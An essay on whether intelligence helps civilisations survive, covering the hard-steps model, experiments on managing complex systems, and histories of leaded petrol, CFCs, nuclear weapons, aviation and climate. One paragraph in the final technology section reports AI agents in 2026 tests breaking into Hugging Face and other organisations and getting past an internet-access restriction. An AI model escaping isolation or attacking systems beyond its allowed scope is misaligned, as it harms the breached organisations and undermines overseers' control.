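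Even if nearly all civilisations destroy themselves, greater intelligence might still help a species survive. If intelligence evolves slowly everywhere and civilisation grows fast, as in the threshold argument, nearly all civilisations would have begun with barely enough intelligence, and a species with a larger margin might have survived. It is also possible that greater intelligence doesn't help. The silence is consistent with both explanations.

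### Were the earlier steps hard?

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that *a* is very small. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of some ten billion years. If intelligent life usually evolved quickly, Carter reasoned, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. It would also be an odd coincidence if intelligent life usually took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. He concluded that it usually takes far longer, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it evolved within the star's lifetime.

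On this "hard-steps" model, evolution had to pass through *n* very unlikely steps. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. On the few planets where they all happen in time, the last one comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Carter thought there were one or two such steps. Later estimates suggest that the Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years. That puts humans 4.6 billion years into a period of 5.6 billion, or 82 per cent of the way through, which is close to the 83 per cent expected with five hard steps.

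Mills and colleagues find that the same five candidates are popular in the literature: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. These steps occurred at fairly even intervals, as the model predicts. But Mills and colleagues question whether any of them was improbable. A step may look unique because other lineages that took it died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or because the first lineage to take it prevented others from doing so.

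They explain the late arrival of humans by changes in the Earth. People can live permanently only where there is at least 53 to 59 per cent as much oxygen as at sea level today, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The air reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so for roughly the first 91 per cent of its history the Earth could not have supported humans for long. On this view, the steps happened fairly soon after conditions allowed them. Carter had assumed that nothing in the environment delayed intelligent life, but a lack of oxygen may well have done so.

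Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their explanation also depends on oxygen rising predictably, and other planets may never have enough of it. If they are right about Earth and Earth is typical, *a* is larger than Carter thought, and the lack of signs of other civilisations becomes harder to explain unless something stops civilisations after they arise. They propose looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If oxygen is common on old planets, and much more thorough searches still find no technology there, we will have better reason to fear that civilisations rarely last.

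## What experiments show about foreseeing and controlling complex systems

Since the 1970s, psychologists have given people small artificial worlds to run, because nobody can rerun a real civilisation to see how often it fails. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, one of the first to do this, wondered whether human thinking could cope with the world it had built. In *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, Dörner (1983) compared the human mind to the antlers of an extinct giant deer, which were excellent weapons but got caught in brambles.

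### Ten years as mayor

Dörner's best-known simulation was Lohhausen, a small town modeled with more than 2,000 variables. It had a watch factory, a bank, a housing shortage and a swimming pool. Forty-eight people each served as mayor for ten simulated years, which took about ten hours. They could ask any questions they liked, but they had to come up with their own measures.

*Komplexes Problemlösen* (Funke, 1986) reports that the researchers gave each mayor a single score for the state of the town and compared the best 12 with the worst 12. The better mayors worked out what they wanted and kept to it. The worse ones seized on the most conspicuous problem and dropped it when another looked worse. They jumped between topics or got lost in details. The better mayors made more decisions and backed up each main measure with several supporting ones. They also stopped more often to examine their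 own thinking.

Some participants in Dörner's simulations responded to failure by threatening factory workers with execution for sabotage or turning a village into a forced-labour camp behind barbed wire. Others developed headaches, forgot appointments or started debating the purpose of the experiment.

It is hard to tell how much this behaviour contributed to the bad results. A mayor whose town is failing faces more emergencies, so he has more reason to jump from one problem to the next. Comparing only the best and worst quarters of participants also makes the differences look larger than they are across the whole group.

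Other simulations had similar results. In an earlier one, 12 students with an average IQ of 122 advised the people of an imaginary African region, and nearly all the students wrecked a stable system. Funke describes a study that compared 12 aid workers, who had spent six to eight years in developing countries, with 12 people about to start such work. They worked in groups of three, and even the experienced groups failed to stabilise the population.

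### Beer, fish and reindeer

Lohhausen was so complicated that nobody could work out the best possible result. In the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students, researchers can at least compare the players with a good simple rule. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next, and it takes about four weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar a week. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not confer.

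In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) collected 48 supply-chain games and analysed the 11 with reliable records, whose 44 players included MIT students and senior executives. Teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had. Customer demand changed only once, but orders swung wildly, and the factory's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week.

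The main mistake was forgetting beer that was already on its way. Suppose a wholesaler is eight cases short. Each week he orders enough to cover the shortage, minus some share of the extra beer already on order, and he places four orders before any of the extra beer arrives.

| Share of the extra beer on order that he counts | Extra cases ordered in four weeks |
|---|---|
| All of it | 8 |
| 34 per cent | 19 |
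| None | 32 |

Sterman estimated that the average player took into account 34 per cent of the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Only five of the 44 took into account more than two-thirds. He compares them to a diner who is still hungry and so orders another meal every time the waiter passes. Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused, which would have made it hard to learn from the game.

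The players couldn't control the orders other people placed. Moxnes (1998), in *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, removed that difficulty by having 83 people, mostly from the Norwegian fishing industry, each manage a simulated fish stock alone. Each had exclusive rights to the fish, so nobody had to catch them before a rival did. They still built fleets that were on average 60 per cent too large, and they reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. One likely reason is that they started with an unfished stock. Catches from such a stock are large at first, and a fleet sized for them is too big once the extra fish are gone.

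Economists usually explain overfishing as the result of competition between owners, much like the competition between rival governments, but these participants overinvested even though they had no competitors. This is important evidence against the view that such problems come only from the situation people are in.

Moxnes also had people set reindeer quotas in a district where earlier herds had stripped the lichen, as on St Matthew Island. *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (1996) reports that every participant allowed too many animals. Among 48 participants, some received exact figures for how fast lichen grows back at each level, and this helped somewhat. Nobody managed the herd well in the first two years, but over the next two, ten of the people with the figures cut their quotas far enough, compared with one of the others.

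### Bathtubs and carbon dioxide

Lichen, beer and fish are all stocks, amounts that build up or run down over time. Flows are the rates at which something is added to a stock or taken away. In a bath, the water is the stock, and the tap and the drain control the flows:

change in the water = inflow − outflow

If 12 litres of water a minute run into a bath and 6 run out, the bath gains 6 litres a minute. If somebody turns the tap down to 9 litres a minute, the water still rises, but more slowly. It stops rising when the inflow falls to 6.

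Carbon dioxide in the air works in much the same way. In the early 2000s people were emitting about twice as much as oceans and plants removed, so the amount in the air would have kept rising even if emissions had held steady. Stopping the rise would have required cutting emissions by about half, or by more if natural removal weakened.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether educated adults understand how carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. They gave 212 MIT graduate students, most of them trained in science, engineering or mathematics, a short non-technical account of the climate. The students then had to sketch the emissions and removal that would make the concentration of carbon dioxide level off by 2100, which required no calculation. But 84 per cent drew paths that did not fit the concentration, and nearly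 two-thirds showed emissions staying above removal after the concentration had levelled off. In that case the concentration would keep rising, just as a bath keeps filling while more water runs in than drains out.

People also misjudge simple, familiar systems, so ignorance of the climate can't be the whole explanation. In a task Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman described in 2009, people saw a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a store each minute. Fewer than half could say when the store was fullest, which is when people start leaving faster than they arrive. Many seem to assume that a stock, such as the number of shoppers in the store, rises and falls with its inflow.

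The mistake could affect policy, because a voter who thinks steady emissions would mean a steady climate has little reason to want early cuts. In *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World*, Sterman (2011) therefore urged climate scientists to learn how the public thinks before explaining the risks. According to MIT News, Sterman observed that the public fears plane crashes more than the evidence warrants but is complacent about the climate. The experiments don't show how much of this complacency comes from the mistake, since people may also dislike the cost of cutting emissions.

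Delays cause similar trouble. Alcohol takes time to pass from the stomach into the rest of the body. In a simulator designed by Moxnes and Jensen, high-school students tried to reach a target blood alcohol level and overshot it by an average of 86 per cent.

### Growth that doubles

People also find it hard to predict a quantity that grows in proportion to its own size. A sheet of paper is about 0.1 mm thick, and each fold doubles its thickness. Climate Interactive's *ClimateWire Covers Sterman and Importance of Discovery in Climate Breakthroughs* describes a study in which 95 graduate students guessed how thick the paper would be after 42 folds, and their average answer was less than two inches. The paper would pass two inches at the ninth fold, and after 42 it would be about 273,000 miles thick, which is more than the distance to the Moon.

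People underestimate exponential growth even when the figures are realistic. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. At that rate it would reach about 22,000. About two-thirds of the answers were less than a tenth of that.

People will therefore tend to act late on a technology that spreads by doubling. If a harm doubles every year and becomes intolerable in year 10, it is only an eighth as large in year 7 and may still look like a minor nuisance.

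People can correct for their tendency to underestimate rapid growth. In 2020 Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus infections would grow, and that helping them see the mistake increased their support for social distancing. Practice also helps. Funke describes 20 mathematics students who each tried 20 times to land a simulated spacecraft on the Moon. They learned to handle its accelerating fall, though failed landings had no consequences for them.

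### How far ahead experts can see

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied forecasts about the real world, where nobody knows which variables matter, as the designers of a simulation do. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Their forecasts several years ahead were little more accurate than calling every outcome equally likely, and less accurate than simple formulas that extended past trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields. Experts who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big idea.

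Later results were more encouraging. From 2011 Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran a team of thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies. Organisers can score forecasts by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 (0.2²) if the event happens and 0.64 (0.8²) if it doesn't. Tetlock called the best 2 per cent of the volunteers "superforecasters". They stayed good from year to year, so they were not just lucky, and they were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead. A training course of about an hour improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent.

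The tournament shows that people can get better at forecasting with little effort, but most of its questions were settled within about a year. Scientists did not recognize the danger of CFCs until more than 40 years after their invention, and nobody has shown that superforecasters can predict events that far ahead.

Fast technical change is hard to forecast even a few years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about risks and technologies. In 2025 it compared their shorter-term forecasts with what had happened. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that result and three other AI tests, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of about 25 per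 cent and the superforecasters about 10 per cent.

In a separate study published in 2025, most experts expected no AI system to match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030. Results released within months showed that one already had. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent test results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

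The forecasters were too optimistic, however, about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable power and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. If they always erred in the same direction, a government could adjust their forecasts, but it can't know beforehand which technologies will surprise them.

### Do more intelligent people manage better?

More intelligent people were apparently no better at running the simulated town of Lohhausen, since scores on two intelligence tests had no substantial link with success as mayor. This is some evidence against the idea that humans manage technology badly because they lack intelligence. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, say that success depended instead on staying calm and on switching easily between analysing details and seeing the whole.

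Funke had earlier criticized that result because most of the mayors were students, whose intelligence varies less than the general population's, and because nobody had checked whether a mayor would get a similar score a second time. If the correlation between intelligence and control were 0.43 in the whole population, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, it would fall to about 0.30 among students whose intelligence scores vary only two-thirds as widely. A study with 48 participants would miss a correlation of that size nearly half the time, and unreliable control scores would make it even harder to detect.

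A meta-analysis by Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found a correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and the ability to control complex systems. Someone one standard deviation above average in intelligence will on average be 0.43 standard deviations above average at controlling such systems. If we pick two people at random, the more intelligent one will do better about 64 per cent of the time. So intelligence helps, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

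Stadler and colleagues found the strongest link between intelligence and performance in tests made up of several very small systems. Dörner and Funke object that such tests, which involve simple ticket machines, MP3 players and the like, leave out most of what makes real problems hard. A country's leaders, for example, have to choose between conflicting goals without knowing all the relevant variables. Funke also reports that among 70 students who ran a simulated shirt factory, intelligence predicted success only when they had a diagram of how the variables were connected.

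Intelligence may still matter in larger simulations. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* reports that reasoning ability predicted success in simulations of both the shirt factory and a forestry company, and that prior knowledge helped too. Overall, the evidence favours a moderate link between intelligence and performance, which is probably weaker where people can't learn how a system works.

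Research on forecasting has found something similar. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary volunteer forecasters scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70 per cent of the public, and superforecasters higher than about 80 per cent. But a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself predicted who would become a superforecaster about three times as well as intelligence did.

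### Intelligence and cooperation

Managing a technology also requires people to cooperate. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave people an intelligence test, then put the higher and lower scorers in separate groups without telling them why. Within each group, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 12 and the other earned 50. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another.

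The more intelligent and less intelligent groups cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. Small differences in how players responded to a partner's earlier cooperation built up over many rounds. Agreeable and conscientious people also cooperated more, but only for a while.

This is direct evidence against the claim that more intelligent players would just realise sooner that they should cheat. Intelligence seems to help people keep cooperating, at least when their relationship is likely to continue. However, an earlier version of the paper reports that the groups did not differ when another round was less likely. Cooperation could still have been worthwhile in that game, because the formula for repeated play, with these payoffs, requires a player to give the next round only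 8 per cent of the weight of the present one. The result therefore offers little reassurance about a race that one side expects to win permanently. The players could also learn safely by cheating and being cheated, because each mistake lost them only a few units.

### When people don't want the right answer

Unlike the players in these games, people who manage real technologies often have money, a career or a political cause at stake. They may then reason towards the answer they want, which psychologists call motivated reasoning.

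In a study first released in 2013, Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented experiment. Some saw these figures for a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In one experiment, participants used a table of results to judge whether a skin cream helped a rash. The rash improved in 75 per cent of the people who used the cream and in 84 per cent of those who didn't, so the cream appears to do harm. But the largest number in the table was the 223 people who used the cream and improved, and most participants wrongly concluded that it worked. Those who were good with numbers did better. Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a gun ban on crime. In this group, people who were good with numbers did much better when the right answer suited their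 politics, and they were more divided along political lines than people who were bad with numbers.

The finding that skill makes people more partisan has not held up well. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample, which also means that the more numerate participants were no less biased than the rest. Stanovich, West and Toplak similarly concluded in 2013 that people's tendency to favour their own side of an argument is only very weakly related to their intelligence.

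This supports the view that motives matter and weakens Harris's hope that better reasoning alone will make people behave better. A more intelligent chemist might predict a compound's effects more accurately when she has no stake in it, but still be just as likely as a less intelligent one to dismiss a danger from a compound she sells.

Caring about the outcome can also help. Funke describes a simulation in which students ran a town's health service during an epidemic. Thirty faced influenza and 30 faced smallpox. The smallpox group persisted longer, took more sensible measures and got better results. So people can respond to higher stakes, though they respond too weakly to the scale of a problem.

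### From the laboratory to the world

These experiments probably make people look worse at managing than they are. The participants who played mayor of Lohhausen had ten hours to learn about an unfamiliar town and no officials to help them. A beer game takes about 90 minutes, and players aren't allowed to phone one another, which real firms would try first. Governments and companies have specialists, computers and records of past mistakes.

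The beer game also suggests that people can make up for limited minds with a simple rule. The rule that did ten times better than the average team used only information the players had, and a clerk could follow it without understanding it. But somebody has to find the right rule, which is easier when a researcher can simulate the whole system thousands of times, and managers have to trust it when their instinct is to order more.

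But institutions don't always correct these errors. Sterman argues that orders and stocks swing in a similar way in real industries, where people have years of experience and can talk to each other. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* compares the oversized fleets in the experiment, and the tough quotas that followed, with the recent history of fisheries in Norway and elsewhere. Real fishermen usually do have rivals, though, so the resemblance doesn't show how much of the damage is due to misunderstanding.

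Artificial worlds also leave out some of the hardest parts of managing a technology. Their designers have already defined success and written every rule, whereas no one developing CFCs in the 1920s knew to consider the ozone layer. Dörner and Funke ask how much such "toy problems" can reveal about the large problems societies face, but leave the question open.

Applying comparisons between people to comparisons between species is also risky. Among professional basketball players, height may say little about who scores most, but a team whose tallest member was 1.5 metres would lose. Similarly, intelligence could correlate only moderately with performance among humans and still make an enormous difference over a wider range. The benefit could equally level off. Nobody has tested a mind far above the human range on Lohhausen, and the MIT students who misunderstood carbon dioxide were already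 near the top of that range.

Finally, everyone in an experiment faces the same task. The correlation of 0.43 measures how closely intelligence is related to how well people run the same shirt factory, but a more intelligent species would probably build a more complicated factory.

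## How well humans have managed dangerous technologies so far

The people who had to manage leaded petrol, CFCs, nuclear weapons and airliners had decades, expert advice and a great deal at stake, whereas players in a laboratory game have only a few hours to learn an unfamiliar system and little to lose if they fail. The important questions in each case are who foresaw the harm, how long effective action took, and whether ignorance, private interests or rivalry delayed it.

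### Leaded petrol

In 1922, a year before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the manufacturers whether they had considered this. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind the additive, replied that they had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data, yet he was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, see this as the common mistake of treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm.

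In October 1924 the additive killed five workers within about a week at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey where they were making it, and 35 others had severe symptoms. New York banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. This is the dilemma Collingridge described 55 years later. Frank Howard, president of the company that sold the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments.

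The conference on leaded gasoline lasted less than seven hours. A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. Its members warned that longer exposure might still cause disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not do so, and the industry paid for all the research for the next 40 years.

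Alcohol was an alternative to lead in petrol. In 1921 Midgley had driven a car on a petrol blend containing 30 per cent alcohol, and told other engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages", though he thought it would be expensive. By 1925 he and his employer were saying that lead had no known substitute. Government tests in 1933 found that leaded petrol and a blend with 20 per cent alcohol performed almost identically, but nobody published the results.

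The industry's chief researcher, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. But both groups had been exposed to lead at the factory, so the comparison could not support that conclusion. He later looked for an unexposed group in a Mexican farming village, found lead there too, and drew the same conclusion.

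Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, discovered the mistake because lead kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that the amount of lead typically found in people was not natural. He and his colleagues showed that people's bodies contained about 600 times as much lead as those of their pre-industrial ancestors. He turned down research money from the additive's manufacturer, and soon lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

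Lead finally became a problem for the car industry itself in 1970, when General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters. These clean exhaust gases using platinum, which lead ruins. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, American regulators also restricted lead on health grounds, in case somebody invented a converter without platinum. They issued their rule in 1973 and won the last court case about it in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980, lead in American petrol fell by half, and the level in the average American's blood fell by 37 per cent.

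Other countries took much longer. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol in July 2021, and 117 countries had still used it less than 20 years earlier. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated in *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) that ending its use would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, though UNEP had led the campaign against it and had reason to stress the benefits.

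It took 51 years from the first warning about leaded gasoline to an effective American rule, and 99 years to the last sale. Needleman was one of the scientists who fought the industry, so his account isn't neutral, but ignorance alone doesn't easily explain the delay. Nobody had measured the effect of low doses of lead on children's intelligence until the 1970s, partly because the companies controlled the research.

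### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also developed CFCs, but this time nobody had warned him of the danger. People used the gases for more than 40 years before Molina and Rowland recognized it in 1974. The United States and a few other countries then banned CFCs in most spray cans. Manufacturers argued that the science was uncertain, and other uses kept growing.

In 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. Even Molina and Rowland had not predicted this. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments soon strengthened it to a complete phase-out, and every country in the world eventually joined.

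The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because it changed what each country stood to gain. Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with non-members, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Richard Stolarski, an atmospheric scientist who studied ozone depletion, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well.

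*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. That world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Sunburning radiation in the northern summer more than doubled by 2060. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed constant until about 2053 and then almost vanished within five years, so anyone watching only that region would have had very little warning.

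Without the treaty, people would probably have acted later, once the damage was obvious, so the simulation probably exaggerates what the treaty achieved. But some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, so much of the damage would have continued for decades after people stopped emitting them. In the real world, the United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

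Monitoring also helped people enforce the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after authorities there acted.

People were also lucky. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that the industry could have developed similar compounds with bromine instead of CFCs, which contain chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, which Thomas Midgley had no way of knowing when he developed CFCs. Crutzen thought bromine compounds would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to explain it.

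### Nuclear weapons

Scientists in the Franck group warned of a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested a nuclear weapon. Governments understood the warning and built the weapons anyway, mainly because they feared their rivals would. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the world's stockpile has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Treaties against testing and spreading nuclear weapons probably helped limit their spread, as did American promises to defend allies.

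Some of these achievements are now being reversed. In 2019, the United States left its treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. China, which has never accepted such limits, is quickly expanding its arsenal.

Several false alarms and confrontations could also have led to war.

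| Date | What went wrong | What helped to prevent a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1962 | American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had a nuclear torpedo | By one account, the officer Vasili Arkhipov calmed the captain |
| 9 November 1979 | American warning computers displayed a training exercise as a real attack | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip worth 46 cents produced false counts of Soviet missiles | The numbers made no sense, and other sensors showed nothing |
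| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile | Russian leaders waited until it was clearly not heading for Russia |

These incidents are evidence of both danger and competence. In 1979 and 1980 the Americans had independent sensors for checking warnings of an attack, and used them. Petrov's good judgement helped, because he reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles. A different officer might have followed the rules and reported an attack, though his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe him.

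In 2014 researchers at Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, described 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which somebody might have used nuclear weapons by mistake or in a crisis. If each case had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all 13 without a war was 88 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it was still 51 per cent. That none of them led to war is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous they were.

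### Airliners

Flying has the best safety record of the technologies considered here. MIT News reported Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's calculations of the risk of death per passenger boarding on commercial flights worldwide. An MIT News summary of press coverage gives the figures for the decades in between.

| Period | Boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
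| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

Airline passengers now board about five billion times a year. At the 1968–77 death rate, about 14,000 people would die each year, compared with about 365 at the latest rate.

People rarely foresaw the causes of early plane crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and simulated flights by repeatedly pressurizing the cabin until it burst, which showed that repeated pressure had weakened the metal. Engineers everywhere could then design planes to withstand that strain. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, so airlines can learn from errors that hurt nobody.

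Learning from accidents is unusually easy in aviation because the harm from a crash is immediate, public and limited, and passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous.

Interests can still interfere with safety. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manual. Regulators let the model keep flying until a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. The 2018–22 figure includes both crashes and is still the best in the table.

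A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, and an Air India crash killed 260 that June. After the Washington collision, Fortune (2025) noted that the risk of flying had halved about every ten years for half a century. One or two bad years don't reverse such a long trend, though they may be the start of a new one.

### Climate change, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence

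Humans have responded to climate change, but late and incompletely. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from coal could warm the Earth, and President Johnson's science advisers warned him about it in 1965. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming, but the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than they were then. Oil companies contributed to the delay by encouraging doubt about the science, as did each country's incentive to leave the cuts to others. Cheap solar power and new policies have since lowered forecasts of warming by 2100 from about 4 °C to just under 3 °C.

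Scientists acted unusually early on engineered pathogens. In 1974 leading biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Governments had already signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972, but it did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat.

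Many who accept the threshold argument see artificial intelligence as its decisive test, because they expect it to be harder to control than any earlier technology. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept building it. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered its agents' role on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during badly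 configured tests. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI said that another of its agents got past a restriction on internet access on 20 September. The company paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only with additional safeguards. Reuters reported that it had also shelved a release planned for October. Developers therefore noticed failures and stopped within weeks, as trial and error requires, but neither their warnings nor the first pause prevented the next failure.

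### False alarms and forgotten successes

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong, so they may give too gloomy a picture. The same is true of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's collection of case histories. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency drew twelve lessons from the 14 case studies in the first volume (2001). In every case study, authorities had a warning and failed to act in time. Maynard's review, also titled *Late lessons from early warnings*, called the book useful but objected that we can't know how often regulators "get things right".

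*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), examines 88 cases in which somebody claimed that governments had overreacted to a danger. Hansen and Tickner found the cases by searching the literature and interviewing experts, and accepted only four as overreactions: a labelling rule for the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, a plan to grow extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and the American swine flu programme of 1976. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unclear. Most of the others involved alarms that led to no regulation, or measures that reduced one risk and increased another.

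Swine flu shows that responding to a false alarm can do harm. After one soldier in New Jersey died of it, advisers feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine and a few died as a result, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of danger, but others thought that distributing it would then take too long. Given what they knew, it is hard to call them foolish.

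Four out of 88 doesn't measure how often warnings turn out to be false, because Hansen and Tickner took most of their cases from a few critics of regulation, who picked cases that suited them. The review also defined false alarms strictly, counting a case only if a government had acted and there was "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the danger did not exist. This excluded the false claim that a common vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine, although many parents refused it. It also excluded nuclear power, where excessive caution may have done great harm by keeping coal plants open. So the review is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but not that false alarms are rare.

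Successes are easier to overlook than failures because nothing terrible happens. In the late 1970s, American scientists worried that nitrites, which protect cured meat from a deadly form of food poisoning, could also form substances that cause cancer. Regulators lowered the permitted amount of nitrite and required an additive that blocks the reaction. Within a year or so, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of these substances and was still protected against food poisoning. Nobody has counted such cases, so we can learn from the famous failures how management goes wrong, but not how often.

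### What survival proves

Humans have survived all of these technologies, but it is less clear how much credit they deserve for it. Nuclear war is the best example because the record is long and unambiguous. The French mathematician Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from past trials. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen in the next one is

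(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, so the estimated chance of one in the next year is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one in the next 100 years is about 55 per cent. This is lower than a constant risk of 1.2 per cent a year would imply, because each further year without a nuclear war would lower the estimate.

The rule unrealistically assumes that the risk is the same every year and that, before we look at the record, every level of risk is equally likely. The record mainly rules out high risks. If the annual risk had been 3.6 per cent, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of 81 years without a nuclear war. But the record fits an annual risk of 0.1 per cent very well and 1 per cent reasonably well, and that tenfold difference matters if people will have nuclear weapons for centuries.

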